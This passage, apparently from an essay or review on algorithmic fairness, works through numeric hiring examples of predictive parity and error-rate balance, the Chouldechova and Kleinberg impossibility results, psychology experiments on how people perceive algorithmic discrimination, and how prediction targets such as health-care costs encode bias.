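Predictive parity needs the third condition, as one of Kasy and Abebe's examples shows. In group 1, merit is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. In group 0, it is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Each hire costs 0.7, and the employer knows everyone's merit, so it hires everyone except the people in group 1 whose merit is 0. The average merit of its recruits is 2 in group 1 and 1.5 in group 0. The employer therefore fails predictive parity, even though it has perfect information and applies the same cutoff to everyone.

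An auditor might take the result as evidence that the employer favours group 0. The employer could remove the gap by rejecting everyone in group 0 whose merit is 1, although each of them is worth more than the wage. So a profit-maximiser with perfect information always counts as fair under error-rate balance, but always counts as fair under predictive parity only when merit is yes-or-no, such as whether a borrower repays.

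### Profits that are almost perfect

No employer predicts perfectly, so Observation 1 would be of little interest if it failed as soon as the employer made a few mistakes. Kasy proves that it does not. The result measures mistakes by regret, R, which is the profit per applicant that the employer loses compared with knowing everyone's merit. When merit is 0 or 1, rejecting a productive applicant loses 1 − c and hiring an unproductive one loses c, so

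R = (1 − c) · P(M = 1, W = 0) + c · P(M = 0, W = 1).

(Kasy writes w for the wage, which is c here.) Each mistake costs at least the smaller of c and 1 − c. The share of applicants about whom the employer is wrong is therefore at most R/min(c, 1 − c). Even if every one of those mistakes fell on people with merit m in a single group a, the error rate among them could not exceed this share divided by P(A = a, M = m), the proportion of all applicants who are in that position. Adding the limits for the two groups gives

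|E[W | M = m, A = 1] − E[W | M = m, A = 0]| ≤ R/min(c, 1 − c) · [1/P(A = 1, M = m) + 1/P(A = 0, M = m)].

The left side is the gap in selection rates between people of equal merit, which is zero under error-rate balance. A similar formula, with W = d in place of M = m, limits the gap in average merit between groups who received the same decision. As R approaches zero, so do both gaps.

In the running example, the two groups are the same size and 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 are productive. Let c = 0.5 and R = 0.01. For productive applicants the bound is

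(0.01/0.5) · (1/0.15 + 1/0.30) = 0.20.

So the proof shows that the chance of a job differs by at most 20 percentage points between productive members of the two groups. The true maximum is lower, because the proof counts the same mistakes against both groups. With 200 applicants, this level of regret allows four mistakes. The gap is widest if the employer rejects four of the 30 productive members of group 1 and makes no other mistakes, which gives a gap of about 13 percentage points.

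This employer gave up only about 4% of the profit it could have made with perfect knowledge. Whether 13 points is a small sacrifice for that is debatable, and the guarantee weakens as one group becomes smaller. Suppose 900 people apply from group 0 and 100 from group 1, with the same shares of productive applicants as before. If R is still 0.01, the employer can make 20 mistakes. It could reject 20 of the 30 productive applicants from group 1 and none from group 0, and still earn more than 96% of the maximum. Becker made a similar observation about whole economies: when the majority is much larger than the minority, discrimination hardly lowers the majority's income but may greatly reduce the minority's. An employer can therefore be close to maximising profit and still be far from treating a small group fairly, even by the standard of its own objective.

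### A useful but imperfect test

Regret compares the employer with one who knows M, rather than with one who makes the best use of the available information. An employer can therefore have a high R without making any avoidable mistakes.

Suppose 80% of productive applicants and 20% of unproductive applicants pass a test, regardless of group. The wage is again 0.5, and 100 people apply from each group.

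| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Productive applicants who pass | 48 of 60 | 24 of 30 |
| Unproductive applicants who pass | 8 of 40 | 14 of 70 |
| Productive share of those who pass | 48 of 56 (86%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Productive share of those who fail | 12 of 44 (27%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |

In both groups, people who pass bring in more than 0.5 on average, and people who fail bring in less. Hiring exactly those who pass therefore maximises expected profit, even if the employer can take group membership into account. This rule satisfies error-rate balance, since productive applicants have an 80% chance of being hired in either group and unproductive applicants a 20% chance. But it fails predictive parity, since 86% of those hired from one group are productive, compared with 63% from the other.

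An auditor who reasons as Becker did about banks would conclude from group 1's lower average that the employer set a lower bar for that group. The auditor would report favouritism towards the group with fewer jobs, although everyone took the same test and needed the same result.

Correcting the supposed favouritism would have strange effects. The employer cannot raise the average in group 1, because it cannot distinguish between the 38 people who passed. To hire from both groups and satisfy predictive parity, it must lower the average in group 0 to 63% by hiring people who failed. The most profitable way is to keep the 56 who passed and add about 35 of the 44 who failed. Group 0 would then have 91 jobs and group 1 would still have 38.

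Kasy's bound does not rule any of this out. The employer is wrong about 40 of the 200 applicants, so R is 0.1 and the bound on the gap in predictive parity is 1.77. A gap between two shares can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative here. The proof supports Kasy's summary, "profit maximization implies fairness", only if the employer's predictions are also nearly perfect.

The same paper gives an example of a profit-maximising employer who fails the hit-rate test. Half of each group is productive, half of each group passes a screening test, and the wage is 0.5. In group 1, everyone who passes is productive, but in group 0 only 75% are. The employer hires exactly those who pass, so these are also its hit rates. By Becker's reasoning, the gap would indicate prejudice against group 1. Error-rate balance would instead suggest prejudice against group 0, since the employer hires every productive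 applicant from group 1 but only 75% of those from group 0. Both gaps arise because the screening test is less accurate for group 0, not because the employer is prejudiced against either group.

A higher wage creates a more serious conflict between profit and fairness. Suppose the wage rises from 0.5 to 0.65 in the earlier example, where 80% of productive applicants pass the employer's test. Applicants who pass are worth 0.86 on average in group 0, which is still above the wage, but only 0.63 in group 1, which is now below it. An employer that maximises profit and is willing to use group membership will therefore hire 56 people from group 0 and nobody from group 1. The 24 productive applicants from group 1 who passed are rejected because 14 unproductive members of their group passed too.

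This is statistical discrimination, and Kasy describes the merit-based notions of fairness as consistent with it. Error-rate balance is not, and the employer fails it badly because productive applicants have an 80% chance of a job in group 0 and no chance in group 1. A merit-conditional metric can therefore count the most profitable decision as unfair to the disadvantaged group. But this does not help an applicant from group 1 whose M is 0 because of care duties.

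### Why the metrics conflict

It might seem that a better-designed rule could satisfy predictive parity and error-rate balance together. The reason it usually cannot lies in a formula that Chouldechova derived. For any one group, let p be the share of applicants who are productive, v the productive share of those hired, s the share of productive applicants hired and f the share of unproductive applicants hired. The employer hires sp productive people and f(1 − p) unproductive people for each applicant in the group, and the ratio of the second number to the first is (1 − v)/v. Rearranging gives

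f = p/(1 − p) · (1 − v)/v · s.

Predictive parity holds if v is the same in both groups. If s is also the same, f must be proportional to p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 in group 0 and about 0.43 in group 1. Suppose 75% of recruits are productive in each group and the employer hires 80% of productive applicants from each. It must then hire 40% of the unproductive applicants from group 0 but only 11% of those from group 1. This gap follows from arithmetic, so no change to the hiring method can remove it while v, s and p stay the same.

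The formula leaves a gap when v = 1. Everyone hired is then productive, so f is zero in both groups, and s can be equal too. For example, an employer that hired half the productive applicants from each group, and nobody else, would satisfy error-rate balance and have equally productive recruits. To rule this out, the theorem must also require equal average merit among the rejected. The example fails that requirement because 43% of those rejected from group 0 would be productive, against 18% in group 1.

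Chouldechova wanted to explain the dispute over COMPAS, where M = 1 means a defendant reoffends within two years. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Among those scored as high-risk, the rates were similar, at 64% for Black and 60% for white defendants in Kasy and Abebe's tabulation, so the score came close to predictive parity. Because the overall reoffending rates differed, the error rates had to differ too. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black and 23% of white defendants had received a high-risk score. Among those who did, 28% of Black and 48% of white defendants had not.

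Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that estimate a probability. Such scores can meet three conditions together only if the groups have equal base rates, meaning the same share of people with M = 1, or if prediction is perfect. The first condition is calibration within each group, so that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 have M = 1. The second is that people with M = 1 have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people with M = 0 do too. They call the second condition "balance for the positive class", a name that Kasy's review gives to predictive parity.

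A short argument shows why. Let h be the average score of people with M = 1 and k the average score of people with M = 0. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate, p:

p = ph + (1 − p)k, and therefore p(1 − h + k) = k.

If h and k are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both values of p only if 1 − h + k = 0. Then k = 0 and h = 1, so everyone with M = 1 has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0.

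The employer's test is imperfect. Applicants who pass it get a calibrated score of 0.86 in group 0 and 0.63 in group 1, while those who fail get 0.27 and 0.10 respectively. Productive applicants therefore score 0.74 on average in group 0 and 0.52 in group 1. The test is equally accurate for both groups, but an individual in group 1 still receives a lower score because fewer of the other applicants from that group are productive.

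All of this applies to human decisions as well as to software. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a report on a workshop of computer scientists and economists, points out that the impossibility results hold for any decision process, including an entirely human one.

### Does better prediction remove the conflict?

Kasy reads the fairness metrics in these theorems as imperfect approximations of the same thing, profit maximisation. Each metric requires error rates to be equal across groups, and maximising profit requires them to be small. Error rates that are nearly zero in every group are also nearly equal, so the conflict between the metrics disappears. Kasy therefore thinks many readers are mistaken to conclude from the theorems that there is a deep moral tension between kinds of fairness, or even that fairness is impossible.

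The mathematics supports this, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove a partial converse. Scores can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or base rates are close to equal. So where base rates differ substantially, only near-perfect prediction can resolve the conflict between the conditions.

The running example shows roughly how accurate the test has to be. Suppose the test gets better at identifying both productive and unproductive applicants, with the wage at 0.5 and everything else unchanged. The employer still hires those who pass.

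| Applicants the test classifies correctly | Productive share of recruits, group 0 / group 1 | Kasy's limit on that gap | People hired, group 0 / group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% / 63% | none | 56 / 38 |
| 95% | 97% / 89% | 48 points | 59 / 32 |
| 99% | 99% / 98% | 10 points | 60 / 30 |
| 100% | 100% / 100% | 0 points | 60 / 30 |

At 95% accuracy, a gap of about eight points remains between the two groups' recruits. Predictions of human behaviour are often much less accurate, as the COMPAS figures show. When a court uses such a score, the choice between predictive parity and error-rate balance affects which innocent people go to jail, and Kasy's limiting case does not help the court choose.

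The last column of the table supports a different part of Kasy's argument. As the test improves, the employer comes closer to satisfying predictive parity, and the difference in jobs between the groups grows from 18 to 30. The unproductive members of group 1 who passed the weaker test are no longer hired, and more of the productive members of group 0 are.

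## Whether passing a fairness test makes an inequality legitimate

Suppose the employer with the perfect test publishes its results. Its hiring satisfies both predictive parity and error-rate balance, and it has hired 60 people from group 0 and 30 from group 1. A rejected applicant, a journalist or a regulator must then decide how far meeting these fairness criteria justifies the gap. Kasy and Abebe fear that people will accept too much of the gap as justified.

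### From a pass to a justification

Written out in steps, the reasoning they object to looks like this:

1. The employer's decisions satisfy a merit-conditional metric.
2. Decisions that satisfy a merit-conditional metric are fair.
3. If decisions are fair, the inequality that results from them is justified.
4. The inequality in jobs is therefore justified.

Kasy and Abebe argue that the metrics' definition of fairness implies that inequality is acceptable whenever merit justifies it, no matter why some people have more merit than others. They reject this conclusion themselves.

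The argument fails because "fair" changes meaning between steps 2 and 3. Step 2 is true if "fair" means only that the employer treated people with equal M equally. Step 3 requires a much broader sense, which also covers whether M was a proper criterion, whether the employer measured it well and how the groups came to differ in it. The employer can pass the test without a good answer to any of these questions.

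"Legitimise" is ambiguous too. It can mean to justify an inequality, which is what the four steps try to do, or it can mean to make people accept one. People often accept things for bad reasons, so a metric could have this effect even though the argument is unsound. The claim about acceptance replaces the two middle steps with claims about psychology:

- People who learn that decisions satisfy the metric tend to believe that the decisions are fair.
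- People who believe that decisions are fair tend to accept the inequality that results.

Kasy and Abebe write that fairness metrics "legitimize and perpetuate" inequalities, which suggests they have both meanings of "legitimize" in mind. Their proofs are relevant only to justification. They show that an employer with an indefensible objective can pass a fairness test, but not how people react when they learn that it has passed.

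### A test for one wrong

Defenders of the metrics can reply that there was never good reason to believe step 3. A merit-conditional metric tests only for the wrong of treating people of equal merit differently. Passing the test certifies nothing else, just as an accountant who finds a tobacco company's books in order has not endorsed smoking.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan take roughly this view in their textbook. Narayanan (2025) recalls in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that they consider error-rate balance a meaningful metric but hold that all fairness metrics are at best diagnostics. A large gap may indicate discrimination somewhere in the wider system of rules, officials and software, but the absence of a gap does not show that the system is sound. The textbook advises against ever treating a metric as a constraint that a system must satisfy.

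Narayanan imagines that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still have been using it to help decide whom to detain before trial, and equal error rates would not answer two objections to that. Detaining people because of a prediction means locking them up for crimes they have not committed, which some legal scholars oppose whatever the defendant's race. Defendants may also be unable to understand or challenge their scores.

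Equal error rates also would not show that the court had set its cutoff in the right place. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, whose work Narayanan cites, asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail is a grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention. If they are right, a court could satisfy error-rate balance and still be wrong to detain anyone based on a score.

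A pass is still some evidence that the inequality is justified. As a rough illustration, suppose an observer thinks that only prejudice or an indefensible objective could make the employer's 60 and 30 unjustified, and gives each an independent 50% chance. The chance that the inequality is justified is then 25%. If the pass rules out prejudice, that chance rises to 50%. For an observer who was already 90% sure that the objective was indefensible, it would rise only from 5% to 10%. For someone who had never thought about the objective, it would rise from 50% to 100%, and Kasy and Abebe have reason to worry about readers of audit reports in this position.

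### When the test becomes a target

The defence works only if people use the metrics as diagnostics, but in much of the research the metrics only limit how a decision-maker pursues its objective. Kasy and Abebe describe a leading approach in which the decision-maker maximises its own objective using only selection rules that satisfy a metric such as predictive parity.

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) criticise this approach in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They argue that fairness metrics are especially vulnerable to this because a gap between groups can have several causes. Poor schooling may have kept people from developing an ability, the records may describe their ability badly, or the model may handle one group's records less well. The data alone cannot show which cause is responsible.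 Each cause needs a different remedy, and an algorithm that adjusts decisions until the gap disappears may apply none of them.

One of their examples is a model that decides who receives preventive treatment for a deadly disease. The treatment has severe side effects. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the model identifies 90% of the people in group 0 who will develop the disease, but only 70% of those in group 1, and produces no false positives. A hospital that used the metric as a diagnostic would ask why the model misses so many people in group 1. Perhaps doctors used to overlook the disease in that group, so the model learned from faulty records.

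Now suppose the hospital must instead give people who will develop the disease the same chance of treatment in both groups. It could refuse treatment to two in every nine of the patients it has correctly identified in group 0, which would lower that group's rate to 70% and help nobody. Or it could raise the rate in group 1 to 90% by treating some people whom the model has classed as healthy. If group 1 has 1,000 members, 100 of whom will develop the disease, the model misses 30. To reach 20 of those 30, the hospital must treat 620 of the 930 people classed as healthy, chosen at random, and 600 of them will suffer the side effects without benefiting.

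Either way, the hospital passes the test, but the model is no better at recognising the disease in group 1 than before. Weerts and colleagues conclude that enforcing a metric often fails to bring about the fair distribution that motivated it, and can harm the people it is meant to protect. Equal rates would ordinarily be some evidence that the model works equally well for both groups, but not when the hospital has adjusted its decisions to produce them.

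### Audits that reassure

Narayanan now doubts that institutions will use fairness metrics as carefully as the textbook recommends. In hiring, bias audits have become standard, and vendors of screening software use them to reassure clients. But as far as Narayanan knows, no vendor has allowed an independent audit of validity, which would check whether the scores predict how well people do the job. Some of these products infer personality from a video interview or from how long a candidate waits before popping a virtual balloon. When journalists tested one video tool, Retorio, it gave the same recording a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face.

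Narayanan has called such tools "elaborate random number generators", and a random number generator does well on several fairness metrics. Suppose the employer in the running example draws lots to hire 40 of the 100 applicants in each group.

| Average result of the lottery | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Productive applicants hired | 24 of 60 (40%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Unproductive applicants hired | 16 of 40 (40%) | 28 of 70 (40%) |
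| All applicants hired | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Productive share of those hired | 24 of 40 (60%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |

The lottery satisfies error-rate balance and demographic parity, although it is useless for finding productive workers. It fails predictive parity, but an auditor could detect this only by knowing how productive the recruits turned out to be. Without any record of M, the auditor can check only demographic parity, which the employer will pass.

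This complaint is almost the opposite of Kasy and Abebe's. They are concerned about software that serves the employer's objective too faithfully, while Narayanan suspects that hiring software may not serve any objective beyond saving money. But in both cases, an audit for bias can draw attention away from a more basic question about the decision.

Narayanan also argues that discrimination is too narrow a concept to describe most of the harm these systems do. Employers use automated personality tests mainly for call-centre, retail and similar jobs, and rarely for the psychologists and engineers who design them. A metric that compares applicants within one system cannot measure this difference, because the engineers never go through that system. In other cases, the main fault is that people have no way to appeal. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 after a scandal over an automated system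 for detecting welfare fraud. Such systems have often accused people using flawed data, without giving them a chance to contest the accusation, and would have been indefensible even if their errors had affected every group equally.

In a third kind of case, people disagree about values. In 2016 an investigation found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the neighbourhoods on the basis of cost and efficiency. Narayanan considers the result unjust, but sees no technical answer to how much of the country's past injustice a delivery company ought to repair. Researchers can write a fairness definition to match almost any answer, so choosing a definition does not settle the disagreement.

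*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion through legal and political theory. Green uses "formal" fairness to mean examining a single decision in isolation. A college that judges every applicant by the same grades and test scores is formally fair, even if one racial group went to much worse schools. Green proposes reducing the disparities that feed into the decision and making the consequences less severe for those who lose.

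Green also observes that debates about whether to adopt an algorithm at all, for example in pretrial hearings and child welfare, often depend on whether it meets a fairness standard. An official who approves an algorithm because it passes is inferring "justified" from "fair", which careful defenders of metrics say we should not do. Telling people that metrics are only diagnostics may therefore not be enough to stop them from making this inference.

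Still, none of this establishes that the audits make injustice worse. Narayanan concedes that they might simply be ineffective, and that it is hard to test the common claim that small improvements forestall deeper reforms. In some cases, a metric has made an inequality less acceptable. ProPublica's figures on error rates turned many people against COMPAS, although the score came close to satisfying predictive parity. Amazon scrapped a program for screening CVs after it proved to be biased against women. Abebe and other colleagues argued in 2020 that computing can draw new attention to old social problems. Experiments are needed to determine whether metrics, on balance, make people more or less tolerant of inequality.

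### Less anger at a machine

Psychologists have mostly studied a related question, which is whether people object less to discrimination when an algorithm is responsible. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies. In several of them, participants read about AeonTech, a fictional technology company that hires almost no women, despite receiving many applications from them, because either an algorithm or a human-resources specialist rates them lower than men in the first stage of selection. Participants then rated their reactions on scales from 0 to 100.

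| Average rating | Algorithm | Human specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice behind the ratings (second study) | 59 | 75 |
| Outrage at the discrimination (second study) | 61 | 73 |
| Outrage at the company before learning of the discrimination (third study) | 24 | 11 |
| Outrage at the company afterwards (third study) | 65 | 60 |
| Negative view of a company that hires few women (fourth study) | 54 | 60 |
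| Positive view of a company that hires many women (fourth study) | 42 | 51 |

In the second study, the difference in outrage disappeared once Bigman and colleagues accounted for perceived prejudice. People seem to have been less angry at the algorithm because they did not think it disliked women. The initial sample of 240 was too small to rule out chance, so the researchers registered an extension and recruited about 800 people in total. They also found less outrage at algorithms in five further samples, including one of 1,503 people from the United Kingdom. In another study, of employees at Norwegian technology companies, the gap was widest among those who considered themselves most knowledgeable about AI, so ignorance alone can't explain it.

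The third study gives less support to the idea that algorithms shield companies from blame. Participants disliked the company's use of an algorithm before they knew of any discrimination. Their outrage then rose by 41 points, compared with 49 for the human specialist, but from a higher starting point. By the end, their anger at the company did not differ significantly between the two cases. In the last study, however, participants were less likely to hold the company legally liable if an algorithm had discriminated.

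Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, come closer to the idea of legitimation. They found that people, including members of stigmatised groups, are less likely to see a gender or racial disparity as biased when it results from an algorithm's decisions, because they believe that algorithms apply the same rules to everyone. As a result, they became more inclined to endorse stereotypes and less willing to act against the disparity, apparently reasoning that if the procedure was even-handed, the difference must lie in the groups themselves.

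That effect would be serious, but it may not be general. In their third study, Bigman and colleagues asked participants whether men are statistically better than women at maths. Average agreement was 20 out of 100, both when the algorithm had discriminated and when the specialist had. This was a single exploratory question, so it doesn't refute the other finding, but it suggests that people can be lenient towards an algorithm without concluding that women are less able.

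Most of these participants were judging decisions about other people, whereas *For Me or Against Me?* examines people who receive an unfavourable decision themselves. They considered the decision fairer when it came from AI than from a human, and reacted less negatively to it. An employer might welcome that result, since rejected applicants are the most likely to complain.

### Less trust in a machine

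Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed 179 people the profiles of ten loan applicants, half of them women, and a prediction of whether each would repay. Some participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions and others that a statistical model had, but the predictions were the same. Participants rated the model's predictions as less fair, by about a third of a standard deviation, and were less willing to have their own bank use the model.

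The experiment also varied whom the mistakes affected. Four men and four women repaid their loans. In the unbiased version, the predictor wrongly labelled two of these men and two of these women as defaulters. In the biased version, it wrongly labelled all four women as defaulters and none of the men. The unbiased predictions therefore satisfy error-rate balance, while the biased ones violate it as badly as possible.

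Participants judged the model much more harshly than the analyst when the first mistake was biased, but not significantly so when it was unbiased. They did not penalise the analyst for bias, and after the first mistake they found the biased analyst, if anything, slightly more acceptable than the unbiased one, though this difference was statistically uncertain. Two participants who had watched the analyst reject every woman called the analyst fair. This suggests that many people do not work out a fairness metric for themselves, even from ten simple cases, so an auditor who announced the metric's result might have considerable influence.

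*Artificial fairness?*, a study of police decisions, found no overall difference in perceived bias between decisions involving an algorithm and those made by a human. Participants instead thought a decision was less biased if it had turned out well, but a good outcome is a poor guide to whether the police treated people equally.

These findings conflict less than they first appear to, because Bigman and colleagues mainly measured anger about discrimination that participants knew had occurred, while Mok and colleagues measured how fair and trustworthy individual predictions seemed. A person can believe that a model has no intent to harm and still not want it to decide who gets a loan. The AeonTech participants who disliked the algorithm from the start but reacted less strongly to its discrimination seem to have held both attitudes.

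People's responses to background information about injustice are also hard to predict. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) told 716 Americans about a hiring algorithm that gave Black applicants lower scores than similarly qualified white applicants. About half first read a short account of past and present racial discrimination in hiring. On a scale from −3 to 3, the account lowered white participants' average fairness rating of the outcomes from −1.3 to −1.6, but raised the average among participants from other racial groups from −1.6 to −1.2.

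Lima and colleagues suggest that reminding people how biased humans have been may make an algorithm look objective by comparison. Every group still considered the algorithm unfair, so none had come to accept the discrimination. The researchers also told some participants that algorithms learn from past human decisions and can perpetuate their biases, but this made little difference to how fair they thought the algorithm was. That result is a problem for critics who assume that people will question a metric once they know the history behind the data.

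### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests whether fairness metrics make people accept inequality. To do that, researchers would have to keep the decisions the same and vary only what participants hear about a fairness test. Bigman and colleagues used fictional external audits in their fourth study, but the audits explained why a company hired few women or many, so the inequality changed along with the report. Mok and colleagues varied the bias in the predictions without showing anyone a metric. Lima and colleagues told all their participants that an investigation had found discrimination.

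*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) comes closest to addressing this question, because it compares reactions to three kinds of algorithm. Liberals and members of racial minorities rated affirmative algorithms, which favour marginalised groups, as highly as fair ones. Conservatives and members of the dominant racial group rated affirmative algorithms as poorly as discriminatory ones. However, the algorithms differed in how they treated people, not just in whether they had passed a test. The results still suggest that passing a merit-conditional metric would matter more to some audiences than to others, since many people do not regard equal treatment at equal merit as the only fair policy.

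Research on managers offers a better precedent for the design. In *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations* (2010), Emilio Castilla and Stephen Benard asked people with managerial experience to recommend bonuses for employees with equivalent performance reviews, and varied only the company's stated values. When those values emphasised merit, participants gave men larger bonuses than women. This finding is about the people making the decisions, and it does not show that anyone else became more willing to accept the unequal bonuses.

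The causal claim about metrics is therefore untested. The mechanism is plausible, since people are less outraged when they see no prejudice, and a passing result on a fairness test might persuade them there was none. But an audit could make them suspicious, or lead them to ask about an inequality they would otherwise overlook.

An experiment could use the employer with 60 and 30 recruits. All participants would see both numbers. One group would be told nothing more, and a second would be told that an independent auditor had found that equally productive applicants had the same chance of a job. A third would also be told that the auditor had not examined why the two groups of applicants differed in productivity, or whether productivity was the right criterion. If Kasy and Abebe are right about acceptance, the second group should object less to the gap than the first. If the auditor's caveats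 removed this effect, clearer audit reports would solve much of the problem. If the caveats made no difference, many participants would presumably believe that productivity justifies the gap, and better reporting would not change their minds.

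## How existing norms enter the prediction target and persist

To judge whether productivity is the right criterion, people need to know what the employer recorded as productivity. Few firms record it directly. They have sales figures, dates of joining and leaving, and managers' ratings, and someone has to decide which of these will define a "good" employee.

### From a goal to a recorded variable

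Computer scientists call this step problem formulation. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) defines it as translating a real-world problem into a prediction task, such as turning a bank's need to choose borrowers into a system with numerical inputs and outputs. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes an employer who wants personable sales staff. Because it is hard to measure how personable someone is, the employer predicts sales instead, and so defines a good employee as one who sells a lot.

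Every available variable reflects more than ability. Sales depend partly on which customers a worker serves and, as in the shoe shop, on those customers' prejudices. Xiao (2025), in *Secondary Bounded Rationality*, points out that a system that favours long predicted tenure may disadvantage women, who leave jobs more often on average. A manager's rating reflects whatever that manager values.

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* examines how such choices come about, drawing on the six months one of its two researchers spent in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary, referred to as CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and hoped to improve the "quality" of these leads. The staff first defined a good lead as one that brought a dealer business, then as someone the dealer could finance. Dealers' past decisions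 would have been the obvious evidence, but few dealers shared them, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about 10% of leads. Market research and word of mouth suggested that applicants with a score above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team made that the definition of a good lead. The model was barely better than chance for people near that threshold, and the company halted the project.

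The substitutions would have affected who got a loan. If CarCorp had matched people to the dealers most likely to approve them, nearly everyone would have had some chance, but the system would have repeated the dealers' existing preferences. A cutoff of 500 would have excluded people whom some dealers had been willing to finance, though it might also have introduced dealers to customers they used to overlook. Passi and Barocas think it is far from obvious which approach is fairer. The team never discussed the question, and its choices depended mostly on what data it had and what more data would cost.

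This is one project at one company, although the researchers saw similar behaviour in others. The case complicates Kasy and Abebe's account, in which the decision-maker has an objective and fairness is measured against it. CarCorp's managers did not set out to exclude everyone with a score below 500. A norm can enter the target because a more suitable variable was missing. An auditor who takes the target as given will then treat an accident as the firm's considered view of merit.

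Even the form of the target variable can change who is selected. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* cites research on choosing taxpayers to audit, which found that predicting the amount of misreported tax selects very different people from predicting whether the amount exceeds some threshold. Suppose one taxpayer has a 90% chance of owing an extra 1,000 and another has a 10% chance of owing an extra 50,000. With a threshold of 500, predicting whether the amount exceeds it selects the first taxpayer, while predicting the amount selects the second, who owes an expected 5,000 compared with 900 for the first.

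### Bad measurement and bad goals

A prediction target may measure merit badly, or it may measure merit well when the goal is objectionable. Fairness metrics are much more useful against bad measurement than against objectionable goals.

Arrests are a common example, since police and courts often use them as a proxy for crime. Suppose 20 of every 100 people in each of two groups commit an offence, but the police arrest only 10 of the offenders in group 0 and all 20 in group 1. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will satisfy error-rate balance if the auditor also measures errors against arrests. If the auditor knows who committed the offences, the same model fails, because it flags half the offenders in group 0 and all of them in group 1. The auditor can use the metric to find the fault, but only with better data than the model had. Passi and Barocas warn that when the same error affects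 both the training and test data, no one can tell from those data when the model is wrong.

Better data do not help when the goal is the problem. In financial-aid leveraging, some American universities predict how much each applicant would pay and how large a discount would persuade them to enrol. Passi and Barocas quote a journalist's example of a $20,000 scholarship that would cover full tuition for one poor student. The university can instead offer $5,000 each to four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Those four students each pay the remaining $15,000 a year, which together brings in an extra $240,000 over four years.

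If M is the revenue that a given amount of aid brings in, poor applicants have a low M even if the university measures it perfectly. Applicants with equal M have the same chance of aid, so the university satisfies error-rate balance. More accurate data would only make it better at identifying students who cannot pay. A critic has to argue that a university should not distribute aid this way, and cannot base that argument on any version of the metric that uses the university's M.

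People may also be slow to question a goal that suits the business. Research described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology examined hiring decisions that counted caring for a child or sick relative against applicants because it might limit overtime. When participants judged whether these decisions were fair, they gave more weight to whether the duties were relevant to the job than to how little control applicants had over them. The researchers suggest that hiring makes people think about the success of the business. If so, many people would side with the company in Kasy's promotion example.

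### When cost stood in for need

The best-documented case of bad measurement comes from health care. American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and they use commercial software to choose whom to enrol. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one such algorithm's scores and the medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

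The programme was meant for the patients who would benefit most from it. Health systems assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, and the developers used future health-care costs as a proxy for need. But hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, because Black patients have less access to care.

The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Yet as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes, the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups. With R for the score, C for cost and H for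 the number of chronic conditions, the findings were roughly

E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, white], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white].

A simple comparison of costs would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients cost more on average, at $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker. They had 1.9 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 1.2 for white patients. The shortfall appears only when researchers compare people who are equally ill, for which they need a measure of illness that does not depend on spending. Obermeyer and colleagues had diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. (Even these are incomplete for patients who rarely see a doctor.)

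*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the researchers later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate, and stresses that the original finding concerned one algorithm at one medical centre. Other researchers have since built a tool to detect distorted targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested it on 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, and reports that this sample was enough to identify the least biased target among total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions.

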